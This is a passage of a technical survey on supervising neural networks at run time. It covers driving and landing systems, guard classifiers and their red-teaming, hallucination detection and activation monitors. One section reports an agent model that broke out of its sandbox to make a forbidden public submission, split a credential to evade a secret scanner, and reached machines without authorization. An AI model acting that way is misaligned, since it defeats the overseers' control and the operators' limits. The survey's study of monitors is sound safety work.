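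Stopping needs no human help and suits a slow vehicle in an enclosed area. But a stationary car in a fast lane is a hazard, and an aircraft can stop while taxiing but not while landing. So engineers have to define a safe stop for each phase of operation. A car might continue to the hard shoulder, but only if it can still detect the edge of the road after the alarm.

### A larger model as fallback

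If an error costs money or convenience rather than lives, the fallback can be a better model. Weiss and Tonella (2023), in *Adopting Two Supervisors for Efficient Use of Large-Scale Remote Deep Neural Networks*, propose this for devices such as phones, which can run only a small model themselves:

1. The small local model answers, and a first supervisor checks its confidence.
2. If the confidence is above a first threshold, the system uses the answer.
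3. Otherwise, it sends the input to a large remote model, and a second supervisor checks that model's confidence.
4. If the confidence is above a second threshold, the system uses the remote answer. If not, it raises an alarm, for example to call a person.

The first threshold determines how many remote calls the operator has to pay for. The second determines how often the system gives no answer. The table shows how many inputs had to go to the remote model before the combined system was about as accurate as the remote model alone. (For the GitHub issues, the two accuracy figures are F1 scores.)

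| Task | Accuracy, local model | Accuracy, remote model | Inputs sent to the remote model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 79.4% | 89.5% | 55% |
| GitHub issues, sorted by type | 71.1% | 82.3% | 60% |
| ImageNet photographs | 67.8% | 85.2% | 60% |

In a fourth task, the models answered questions about Wikipedia articles. When every question had an answer in the text, the system matched the remote model with about a third of the calls (38% in one place in the paper and 33% in another). With 59% of the calls, it gave 72.2% exact answers, compared with 69.5% for the remote model alone. A combination can beat its stronger model if the weaker one gets some cases right that the stronger one gets wrong, and the supervisor recognises them.

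The average delay fell too. If $t_l$ is the time for the local model and its supervisor, $t_r$ the time for a remote call and $r$ the share of inputs sent on, the average is $t_l + r\,t_r$. For film reviews, this gives $0.05 + 0.55 \times 0.32 = 0.23$ seconds, compared with 0.32 for the remote model alone. However, the difficult inputs take 0.37 seconds, longer than before, because they wait for both models. A designer with a fixed deadline has to plan for this longer delay.

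The second supervisor also helped in most tests. With both supervisors set for a false alarm rate of 5%, the film review system accepted 92% of inputs and was right on 92% of those. The local model with its own supervisor accepted 93% and was right on 82% of those. The result was less clear when the Wikipedia questions included many that the text didn't answer. At a false alarm rate of 10%, the two-model system was right on 34% of accepted answers, while the local model alone was right on 39%. A wrong answer that the local model gives with high confidence never reaches the second supervisor, so tightening the second threshold can't remove it.

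The savings may be somewhat overstated, because the thresholds were chosen and judged on the same results. Weiss and Tonella also used mostly ordinary data and call for tests with outliers. In unfamiliar conditions, the local model might send far more inputs to the larger model, which raises the cost, or it might be confidently wrong and send too few. A larger model also does not help with inherently ambiguous inputs, such as a review that praises and condemns a film equally.

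### When no fallback works in time

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 70 km/h on a bend when a person becomes visible 20 metres ahead. Its network outputs "lane clear", and its supervisor immediately flags this output as untrustworthy. At that speed, the car would reach the person in 1.03 seconds. The table compares three fallbacks, assuming the car brakes at 8 m/s². The delay for the remote model is the average that Weiss and Tonella measured for the Wikipedia questions, so it is only an illustration.

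| Fallback | Time before braking | Distance needed to stop | Speed on reaching the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic braking, after two images | 0.2 s | 28 m | 39 km/h |
| Remote model, then braking | 0.73 s | 38 m | 61 km/h |
| Handover to the driver | 10 s | 218 m | 70 km/h |

If handover is the only fallback, the supervisor is useless here, because the car would hit the person at full speed even if the supervisor detected every error. Automatic braking at least makes the collision less severe. The figures optimistically assume that the brakes reach full force at once. In one SMIRK test, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away while the car was travelling at 16 m/s. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity, but the car still hit the pedestrian at 15.99 m/s.

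A lower speed would solve this problem, even without a better anomaly score. At 58 km/h, the car in the example could brake after two images and stop within 20 metres. The Simplex condition also applies to a person who is not yet visible, so the designers have to limit the speed wherever the view is short, before any alarm, to keep a fallback available.

### Testing the whole system

The SMIRK team ran 25 scenarios with a pedestrian on a collision course and 13 with a shape, then repeated them all with random changes of up to 10% in the distances, speeds and angles. SMIRK never braked for a shape. In the 25 original pedestrian scenarios, it always braked at the first possible image and avoided 23 collisions. In one of the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 metres away, and SMIRK slowed the car from 11 to 3.1 m/s before the impact.

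These are small numbers. Even if the 26 runs with shapes were independent, success in all of them is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a ghost-braking rate as high as 11%. The trouble with the road worker also didn't show up in the scenarios. SMIRK braked for him in all four of the 25 original scenarios where he appeared, although the supervisor had rejected thousands of images of him in the earlier test. The two tests complement each other because the image test covers many more views of each person and the driving test shows whether braking helps.

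Borg and colleagues claim sufficient evidence of safety only for the simulator and SMIRK's narrow operating conditions, and they warn that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle. They give several reasons for caution:

- Nothing appears in the simulated scenes unless somebody puts it there, so the network and the supervisor met very few kinds of object that were not pedestrians.
- Every pedestrian had the same radar signature, and every shape had one simple spherical signature. More realistic signatures might have changed the results.
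- Nobody has systematically examined which parts of the safety case would hold for a real car. The team expects the requirements to carry over, but not the data or the evidence from deployment.

### Drift and new models

SMIRK has never been in service, but a real system could use one precaution from its data tests. The team recorded the distribution of colours in its images as a reference to compare with any images it might add later. Night images would differ sharply from that reference.

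He and Schumann studied a network whose training images were all taken at 9 am. It performed well around noon but practically stopped working after 2 pm, when the aircraft's shadow fell across the runway. Their supervisor therefore allows operation only between 9 am and 2:30 pm. This limit is easy to check, but it depends on the season and the direction of the runway, so engineers would have to work it out again for each airport.

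A team that changes the model also has to test the supervisor again. If SMIRK's team retrained the network and it drew slightly larger boxes, more background would reach the autoencoder and the reconstruction errors would shift. The threshold of 0.004 would then give different false alarm and detection rates. The team would have to run the old and new versions on the same recordings, compare their alarms and set the threshold again. Weiss and Tonella suggest retraining the local model on the inputs that the first supervisor rejects. This should reduce remote calls, but it changes the supervised model, so both thresholds need checking afterwards.

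### What the rules ask

ISO 21448, published in 2022, is an international standard for road vehicles. It covers hazards that arise without any malfunction, such as when a camera system works as built but misjudges a scene. As Borg and colleagues summarise the process, developers identify the conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, change the function if the risk is too high, test the known scenarios and search for unknown ones. Adding a supervisor is one way to change the function. The standard also calls for manufacturers to keep monitoring for new hazards once the cars are on the road. It does not cover deliberate attacks, which other standards address.

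ISO/PAS 8800 followed in December 2024 and deals specifically with AI in road vehicles, including measures during operation. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before there is enough agreement for a full standard. Neither text prescribes an anomaly score or a detection rate, so a manufacturer has to choose both and justify them in its safety case.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first usable guidance on machine learning in 2021. Applicants were to decide whether they had sufficient evidence about the network, and to add other means of reducing the risk if they did not. He and Schumann present their supervisor as such a means. EASA is more specific about monitoring in its concept paper of March 2024. It asks applicants to check during operation that inputs stay within the operating conditions and outputs within their performance limits,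 and to inform the user when they do not.

The concept paper is guidance and not law. In November 2025 EASA moved towards formal rules by publishing NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment that contains draft specifications for trustworthy AI. The notice opens a consultation, and its text can change before EASA adopts it.

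## How are language models and agents supervised?

A chat assistant accepts any text and can return any text, so its operator can't specify operating conditions as narrow as a landing aircraft's approach cone. Instead, a written policy defines what is unwanted, and whether a sentence breaches it often depends on what came before. For example, "Mix the first two and leave them overnight" is harmless in an answer about bread but might be dangerous in an answer about explosives.

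A supervisor that judges text against a policy is a guard classifier. Most have the same parts:

- a policy that describes forbidden content and, ideally, permitted content
- training examples, which people label or language models generate
- a score for the prompt, computed before the supervised model answers
- a score for the answer, which the supervisor may update while the model writes
- an action for when a score exceeds its threshold, such as refusing, cutting off the answer or calling a larger classifier

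### Llama Guard

Earlier tools for moderating website posts applied a fixed policy and did not distinguish a user's text from an assistant's. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) treated judging each as a separate task. In one example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The reply breaches the rule against helping to plan crimes, even though the question is safe.

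Llama Guard is a language model with 7 billion parameters. Its prompt contains the policy, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe", then lists any categories that the text violates. The probability that the first word is "unsafe" serves as the anomaly score.

The team at Meta collected 13,997 prompts and answers, had in-house experts label them, and trained the classifier on three quarters of them. To make the classifier follow whatever policy it receives, the team also deleted rules from the policy in some training examples. If they deleted every rule that a text violated, they changed its label to "safe".

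On its team's own test set, Llama Guard had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.945 for prompts and 0.953 for answers, compared with 0.764 and 0.769 for OpenAI's moderation tool. That test favours Llama Guard, because the labels follow the policy Llama Guard was trained on. On OpenAI's test set, Llama Guard scored 0.847 and OpenAI's tool scored 0.856. Adding two to four examples per category to Llama Guard's prompt raised its score to 0.872.

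Some categories had very few examples (only 89 prompts concerned self-harm), and all the labelled data were in English. Inan and colleagues also warn that a text might contain instructions that alter the classifier's judgment.

### Making training data from written rules

Labelling by hand is slow, and a new policy needs new labels. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore had language models write the training data. Their employer, Anthropic, wanted to block detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

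They began with a "constitution", a list of forbidden and permitted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. The permitted list includes school chemistry and the way soap works. The data then came from these steps:

1. A language model without safety training wrote prompts covering both lists.
2. It wrote harmful and harmless answers to those prompts.
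3. Another language model removed any refusals, which would have taught the classifier the wrong lesson.
4. The team varied the examples by translating, paraphrasing and disguising them.
5. A language model invented further attacks from descriptions of known ones.
6. The team added ordinary harmless text, which it had collected from contractors.

The permitted list keeps the classifier from treating every mention of purification as suspicious, and Sharma and colleagues consider it essential for limiting wrongful refusals. The team can respond to a new danger by editing the lists, generating new data and retraining the classifier.

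### Scoring an answer while the model writes it

The 2025 system has one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. Users expect to see an answer while the model is writing it, so the second classifier gives a new score after every token (a word or part of a word). The score estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the threshold is 0.6 and the first three scores are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.65, the system stops the answer at the third token.

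A premature alarm ends a harmless answer for good. The team therefore trained the classifier partly on the highest score so far:

$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t) + \omega \max_{k \le t} \sigma(z_k)$$

Here $z_t$ is the raw score after token $t$, and $\sigma$ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. The weight $\omega$ starts at 0 to keep training stable and reaches 1 three quarters of the way through. When $\omega$ is 1, a high score early in a harmless answer counts as an error at every later token too, so the classifier learns to give high scores only on stronger evidence.

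Waiting to stop an answer can let harmful text through. In a test on 10,000 answers to attacks, the system blocked 96.7%. When Sharma and colleagues cut off the answers at the token that caused the alarm, 117 of them already contained harmful information. In another test, a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after an alarm, so the code that stops the answer needs testing as well as the classifier.

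### What the 2025 system achieved

The best-known result comes from a prototype that was too strict to use because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service. Anthropic invited outsiders to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a method that worked on all ten of its forbidden questions. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,700 hours trying, and no attack they reported got the protected model to answer all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model.

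A later version used smaller classifiers and a constitution for chemical weapons only. It blocked over 95% of automatically generated attacks, compared with 14% for the supervised model alone. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The classifiers increased the computation needed by 23.7%. This version was practical, but the human attackers had tested the prototype, so the two results together don't show that a practical system could resist thousands of hours of human attack.

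The policy also affects the refusal rate. The improved method had a false alarm rate of about 1.74% on real traffic when it used the prototype's broader constitution.

### Judging the prompt and answer together

The answer classifier never received the prompt, so it could miss a harmful answer about "food flavourings" if the prompt had given that phrase another meaning. The prompt classifier could also miss a harmful request split into scattered pieces, because the request became recognisable only once the model put the pieces together in its answer.

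In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with one "exchange classifier". It scores the prompt, then keeps scoring the prompt and answer together as the answer is generated. This used 50% more compute than their version of the older design, because a larger model now had to read the answer.

They again paid people to attack the systems. They counted a method as a serious weakness if it got a system to answer at least six of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gave. The attackers found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier and 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older design. The exchange classifier's rate was less than half the older design's, but if the two were equally strong, a gap at least this large would still arise by chance about one time in four.

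### A cheap check before a costly one

Nearly all traffic is harmless, so running the best classifier on everything wastes computation. The next version put a smaller exchange classifier in front, which used about a third as much computation as the main one and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the main classifier uses 1 unit of computation per exchange, the pair uses $1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43$ units on average, and the small classifier accounts for 77% of that. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this reduced computation by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier.

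*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces such cascades to object detection in 2001, when Viola and Jones used a first layer that needed little computation to discard most of the image regions that didn't contain the object. A false alarm in the first stage only triggers a second check, so designers can set that stage's threshold low. An attack that the first stage misses never reaches the main classifier, so Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold to flag the vast majority of known attacks. OpenAI has used a simpler first stage that only checks whether a conversation concerns biology.

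In Anthropic's final version, the first check is a probe, a simple formula applied to the supervised model's internal values. It therefore takes very little compute, but it isn't a supervisor in the sense used here. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to an external classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
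|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then external classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is the clearest gain. The evidence for better protection is stronger when the three newer systems are combined, with 8 weaknesses in 993,000 attempts. If the newer systems were no better than the older design, a gap that large would occur by chance a little less than one time in twenty. The comparison is rough because the supervised models differed and the questions and rewards changed partway through. Skilled attackers outside the reward programme found general ways round the third system, given enough effort and automation.

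The final system built by Cunningham and colleagues refused 0.05% of requests, or one in 2,000. They compare this with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so the improvement is smaller than their comparison suggests. Both intermediate systems refused a smaller share of requests than the final one. These rates also include requests that the system was right to refuse, but since harmful requests are rare, a substantial share of the refusals may still be wrongful.

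### Reading the policy at run time

An operator who changes a constitution has to retrain the classifier. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents an alternative with either 120 billion or 20 billion parameters. The developer puts a policy in the classifier's prompt, and the classifier reasons about how the policy applies before it labels the text. Llama Guard also received a policy in its prompt, but it labeled the text without reasoning first.

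With OpenAI's open-weight safety models, a gaming forum can ban tips on cheating without collecting any examples. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that a rule change takes hours instead of weeks. Moderators can also read the reasoning behind a decision, which may help them find a badly worded rule.

OpenAI tested the classifiers on several policies at once and counted a result as correct only if every label was right. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives these results:

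| Model | All labels correct |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal policy-reading classifier | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120 billion parameters | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion parameters | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% |
| The 120-billion model before this training | 32.5% |

These figures sound low partly because the measure is strict. If errors were independent, a classifier that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies would get all five right only 47% of the time. OpenAI doesn't report accuracy for single policies, so it's hard to tell how often a developer with one policy would get a wrong label.

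OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than one that reasons from a written policy, and recommends considering that kind of training for complex risks. Reasoning also takes time and computation, so in its own products OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose what the policy-reading classifier should examine, and sometimes runs that check in the background. When it does, users get their answers quickly but may read part of a forbidden answer before the classifier flags it. The written reasoning can also contain invented content, including rules that aren't in the policy, so it isn't a reliable record of why the classifier chose a label.

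The better choice depends on how often the rules change and how much harm a missed violation can do. Generating data and training a classifier is easy to justify for a fixed list of weapons topics. A small forum with its own changing rules will probably never have enough examples to train one. A new rule might also help with kinds of failure missing from the training data. The guard classifiers tested by Feng and colleagues did badly on such failures, but OpenAI's tests don't measure whether new rules help with them.

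### Semantic entropy

Neither kind of guard classifier can use a policy to determine whether a factual answer is true. Without a source document to compare the answer with, a supervisor can send the supervised model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree.

The difficulty is that answers can differ in wording and still agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solve this by comparing meanings:

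1. Sample several answers to the same question (they used ten).
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A language model, or a smaller model trained for the task, makes this judgment.
3. Compute the entropy as for class probabilities, but use the share of answers in each group instead of the probability of each class.

One of their examples is about sotorasib, a cancer drug that targets a protein variant called KRAS G12C. When asked for the drug's target, a model sometimes answered G12C and sometimes G12D. The table shows the semantic entropy for some possible sets of ten answers.

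| Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| G12C in ten different wordings | 0 |
| Six G12C, three G12D, one another protein | 0.90 |
| Ten different proteins | 2.30 |
| G12D in ten different wordings | 0 |

The entropy in the second row is $-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.90$. If the supervisor compared exact wordings instead, the first row would have an entropy of 2.30, and a correct answer would look like a wild guess.

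This version needs only the model's text, so it works through an API. The full version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, as does *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for such detectors. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions performed about equally well. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy measure that ignored meaning and 0.687 for a detector trained on the model's internal values. The models tested date from 2023 or earlier, and current models may make a different mix of errors.

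Grouping can separate answers that are compatible. When one answer gave a launch date as 1998 and two gave it as 1 October 1998, the method put them in different groups because the full date implies the year but not vice versa. The three answers had an entropy of 0.64, although all were correct.

To check longer texts, in this case biographies written by GPT-4, the team first used a language model to divide each text into single claims and write questions that each claim would answer. The team then sampled three new answers to each question and computed the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. A claim's anomaly score was the average entropy over its questions.

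Sampling ten answers instead of one multiplies the computation needed, and comparing every pair in both directions takes another 90 judgments. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes that estimate semantic entropy with less computation, but the probes need access to the model's internal values.

### Why a consistent error escapes

The answers in the last row of the table are all wrong, but their entropy is still 0. Semantic entropy measures how much the answers vary, and a model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it in every sample. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect answers that are wrong and arbitrary, which they call confabulations, and state that it doesn't help with systematic errors. Taking more samples won't help. If a model gives the same wrong answer 99% of the time, ten samples will all agree about 90% of the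 time.

More recent work confirms that this gap matters. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) calls such errors stubborn and regards them as a fundamental failure of methods that rely on disagreement. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) sorted wrong answers by whether they persisted when the prompt changed. The persistent errors were substantially harder for existing methods to correct, and also harder to detect by prompting the model to express uncertainty. (That paper uses "confabulation" for persistent errors, the opposite of the meaning in Farquhar's paper, so readers can't compare the two by that word.)

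A supervisor can use outside evidence to expose a persistent error. It splits an answer into claims, searches for relevant sources and checks whether they support each claim. *HalluScan* (2026) notes that this method depends on how well the supervisor splits the answer and finds the evidence. A second language model can also act as judge, but it may invent claims, and if it was trained on similar text, it may share the first model's misconception.

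### Agents and sequences of actions

An agent is a language model that uses tools, for example to run commands or edit files. A supervisor can check each proposed action against a list of permissions, but a combination of individually harmless actions can still cause harm. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports two cases from limited internal use of a model that could work alone for long periods.

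In the first, the model was working on a public benchmark for training small language models. It had been told to post the results only on Slack, an internal messaging service, but the benchmark's own instructions asked for a public submission on the software site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to block outside access, and made the public submission. Submitting code to GitHub is an ordinary action for a programming agent, but here it violated an earlier instruction.

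In the second case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an access credential in the text. The model then split the credential in two, disguised the parts and rejoined them while the program was running, so the scanner, which checked for the complete credential, did not detect it. The model had openly explained its purpose in its comments to the user, so a supervisor that read the whole record could have caught this without access to internal values.

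Combining weak evidence from several steps can greatly change a supervisor's estimate. Suppose one session in 1,000 involves an attempt to get round a restriction, and the supervisor detects seven steps that are each three times as common in such sessions as in ordinary ones. One of these steps raises the odds of an attempt from about 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, which is too low to justify an alarm. If the steps are independent, all seven multiply the odds by $3^7 = 2{,}187$, to about 2 to 1 in favour of an attempt. A supervisor that judges steps separately would need a very low alarm threshold to react to any of them. Even with a false alarm rate of 0.1% per step, it would interrupt an ordinary session of 2,000 steps about twice.

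OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions as it develops. The monitor looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety limit. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if it was a false alarm. Pausing suits an agent better than a car, because most of an agent's work can wait for a person.

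OpenAI tested the new safeguards by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low in severity. It then restored limited access, and reported in July 2026 that it had observed no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. OpenAI published no detection rate or false alarm rate, and the model doesn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in a replay. In one of the "low-severity" misses, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to stop on its machine, and the command did no damage only because it timed out. In another, the model connected to other machines without a good reason and tried but failed to reach some that belonged to other employees.

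Reviewing long sequences also takes a lot of computation. If an agent takes 1,000 actions and each adds 500 tokens to the record, a monitor that rereads the whole record after every action processes about 250 million tokens. Rereading it after every 50 actions reduces the total to about 5 million, but up to 49 actions can then take place before the next review. A monitor can avoid much of the rereading by storing intermediate results, as the exchange classifiers do.

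After OpenAI restored access, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was slowing its training because unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to remarks the newsletter thezvi reprinted in August 2026. He added that the company had shifted a lot of computing capacity to new monitoring systems and alignment research.

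## What does a supervisor miss by seeing only inputs and outputs?

A supervisor that sees only inputs and outputs cannot distinguish a right answer reached for a good reason from one reached for a bad reason. Suppose a steering network has learned to follow the crash barrier instead of the lane markings. On every road with a barrier, it steers correctly and the camera images look ordinary, so the supervisor has no reason to raise an alarm. The network starts to steer wrongly at the first gap in the barrier. An engineer who could read the network's internal values might have noticed much earlier that they hardly changed when the lane markings disappeared.

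The network's internal values can show how it processed an image of the road. They contain no extra information about the road itself, because the network computes them from the same image that the supervisor receives.

### Recording the normal range of activity

One of the simplest ways to use them comes from Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*. It is the Outside-the-Box monitor that Guérin and colleagues later tested, and it watches one or more layers near the network's output:

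1. Run the training images through the finished network and keep those it classifies correctly.
2. For each class, record the lowest and highest value of every neuron in the watched layer. Together, these ranges form a box.
3. During operation, accept an answer only if every neuron's value lies within the box for the class the network has chosen.

In a small example with two neurons, five training inputs of one class produce the values (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30) and (0, 0.39). The monitor's box spans the lowest to the highest value of each neuron, which is 0 to 0.04 for the first and 0.27 to 0.39 for the second. If the network assigns a new input to this class and the neurons' values are 0.02 and 0.35, the monitor accepts the answer. If the values are 0.20 and 0.35, it raises an alarm because the first value is outside the box, even if the network's confidence is 99%.

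A box can also contain combinations of values that never occurred in training. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) gives an example with one group of points at (0.2, 0.8), (0.1, 0.5) and (0.1, 1.0) and another at (1.0, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.2). A single box around all five points also contains (0.9, 0.9), which is far from all of them. Separate boxes around the two groups leave out most of the empty space and touch only 7 cells of a 25-cell grid. Henzinger and colleagues therefore group the training values first and give each class several boxes.

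Tighter boxes cause more false alarms, because an ordinary new image may fall just outside them. Designers can enlarge every box by a fixed percentage, and the percentage needed to include a new case can serve as its anomaly score. On handwritten digits, with five of the ten classes unknown to the network, enlarging the boxes by 9% eliminated the false alarms.

To test the method, Henzinger and colleagues trained networks on only some of the classes in four image datasets and used the remaining classes as unfamiliar inputs. A threshold on the softmax probability did poorly when the network was trained on few classes, because the network often gave unfamiliar images probabilities near 1 too. The boxes did better, and checking an image took less than a millisecond on a laptop. Adding the test images of known classes to the boxes necessarily eliminated the false alarms, since a box never rejects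 an example used to build it, but the larger boxes often still caught almost as many unfamiliar images as before.

Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that being inside a box is weak evidence that an answer is right. Wu and colleagues therefore also build boxes from the network's wrong answers. Their monitor accepts a case that falls only in a box of right answers, marks a case as uncertain if it falls in both kinds of box, and rejects everything else. If the two kinds still overlap after the designers shrink them, the network itself probably fails to separate right cases from wrong ones in that layer.

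### SelfOracle against methods with more access

Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, compared SelfOracle, the autoencoder that checks camera images, with three methods they class as "white-box", meaning that these need access to the model:

- ThirdEye computes attention maps, which show how much each part of the image influenced the steering, and derives an anomaly score from them.
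- Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times on the same image, switching off a random selection of neurons each time, and measures how much the steering angles vary.
- A deep ensemble measures how much the angles differ between several networks with the same design and training data but different random starting values.

If five networks return steering angles of 1°, 2°, 2°, 2° and 3°, their average is 2° and the standard deviation is 0.6°. If they return −8°, −1°, 2°, 5° and 12°, the average is still 2°, but the standard deviation is 6.6°. A car that used only the average would steer the same way in both cases, but the ensemble's anomaly score would be much higher in the second.

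The test used 265 failures from a driving simulator. Some occurred in extreme weather or darkness and others in milder rain, fog or snow. The rest came from deliberately faulty versions of the steering network, which sometimes steered the car off the road in sunshine. Grewal and colleagues set the thresholds from normal sunny driving and looked for alarms one, two and three seconds before each failure. The table gives the average detection rate and, in brackets, the share of alarms that were justified.

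| Method | Extreme weather | Milder weather | Faulty networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 95% (72%) | 84% (44%) | 57% (65%) |
| ThirdEye | 94% (19%) | 75% (12%) | 95% (43%) |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | 96% (22%) | 83% (26%) | 95% (63%) |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 100% (42%) | 89% (91%) | 92% (100%) |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 100% (100%) | 90% (91%) | 93% (98%) |

SelfOracle did worst on the faulty networks, as expected, because sunny images resemble its training images no matter how badly the network steers. It detected 82% of these failures one second ahead but only 41% three seconds ahead. In bad weather, however, it detected about as many failures as ThirdEye and dropout, with a much smaller share of false alarms.

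The ensembles performed best overall, but they are poor evidence for looking inside a model because they compare only the outputs of several networks. A carmaker with suitable training data could run an ensemble beside a steering network without seeing inside that network. Grewal and colleagues also took the failures from an existing dataset and trained new steering networks for the dropout and ensemble methods, so these methods probably had no access to the internal values of the networks that had failed. They may have responded to something visible in the images, such as a car drifting towards the edge of its lane. SelfOracle received the same images, but its autoencoder had learned to reconstruct images, whereas the other networks had learned which parts of an image matter for steering.

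The false alarm figures also need care. The paper's abstract says that ensembles detected most failures "without any false alarms", but more than half of the five-network ensemble's alarms in extreme weather were false. Each method used the threshold setting that gave it the best results in this test, with an expected false alarm rate of 5% for ThirdEye, 1% for SelfOracle and 0.1% for the ensembles, so part of the difference between the methods comes from the thresholds. The paper is also inconsistent about whether it counted false alarms in sunny driving or in abnormal conditions.

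The ensemble of five took 2.5 milliseconds per image, SelfOracle took 12.8, dropout with 32 runs took 13.6, and the ensemble of 50 took 17.7. ThirdEye was about a hundred times slower than the ensembles. These figures depend heavily on the size of the model. Each steering network occupied only 4.7 megabytes, so 50 of them fitted into 1.37 gigabytes of memory. Five copies of a large vision model would put a much heavier load on a car's computer.

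### A valid image, a confident answer and no runway

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (May 2026) makes a more direct case for internal access. It argues that an image can look valid and the network can return a precise answer even when the features that should support that answer are missing from the network's internal values.

One network locates the four corners of a runway in an image. It divides the image into 256 patches, gives each patch a weight for each corner, and returns the weighted average of the patch positions. Because the weights for each corner add up to 1, the network always returns four positions, whether or not the image contains a runway. If it weighted all patches equally, it would place all four corners in the middle of the image, and a simple plausibility check could reject them. But if it gave most of the weight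 to patches along the edges of a straight road, the result might resemble a runway and pass any check that uses only the output.

The check on the internal values has three steps:

1. A technique called dictionary learning describes the internal values of each patch as a combination of at most 8 out of 512 recurring patterns.
2. The dataset contains images from two simulators and two satellite services. Patterns that are about equally common in all four sources count as content, such as runway edges and threshold markings. Patterns concentrated in one or two sources count as style, such as a particular colour palette.
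3. A small classifier judges from the patterns present in a new image whether the network has found enough to support its answer.

About 82% of the network's reliance was on content patterns. The classifier needed only 34 of the 512 patterns to separate images with and without a runway, with an AUROC of 0.96.

The images without a runway were sections of the same pictures, chosen so that all four corners of the runway lay outside the frame, so they are a fair example of valid-looking input. However, the test doesn't include the most worrying case, a runway in plain view that the network fails to detect. The paper also doesn't compare its method with supervisors that use only inputs or outputs, and a separate network trained to recognise runways might have separated these images equally well. The argument is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show that internal access was necessary.

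### What internal access costs

A monitor of this kind is specific to one model. If a supplier retrains the network, a neuron that responded to runway edges may respond to something else, so every box or pattern must be recomputed. The landing-system paper leaves open how stable its patterns are when the same network is retrained from scratch. An input supervisor such as SelfOracle can keep running unchanged, but its threshold must be tested again.

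The supplier also has to grant access to the network's internal values, and reading them may not be enough. To use Monte Carlo dropout, Grewal and colleagues had to add a dropout layer between the layers of the steering network, which is impossible with a sealed component.

More fundamentally, the same fault can distort both the network's answer and the internal signals meant to reveal the error. Suppose a pedestrian in dark clothes barely changes the values in a detector's hidden layers. Those values will then resemble the ones for an empty road and fall inside a box built from empty-road values. The last-layer check on the runway detector may have failed on noisy images for a similar reason.

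The box method relies on the watched layers producing similar values for inputs of the same class and different values for inputs of different classes. This may not hold for a class the network has never learned. A network trained to tell cars from lorries may discard whatever distinguishes a lorry from a tram, so a tram's values can fall in the lorry box. The original image still contains the difference, and a supervisor that compares images using a separate encoder might find it. An internal check is therefore better used alongside an input check than in place of one.

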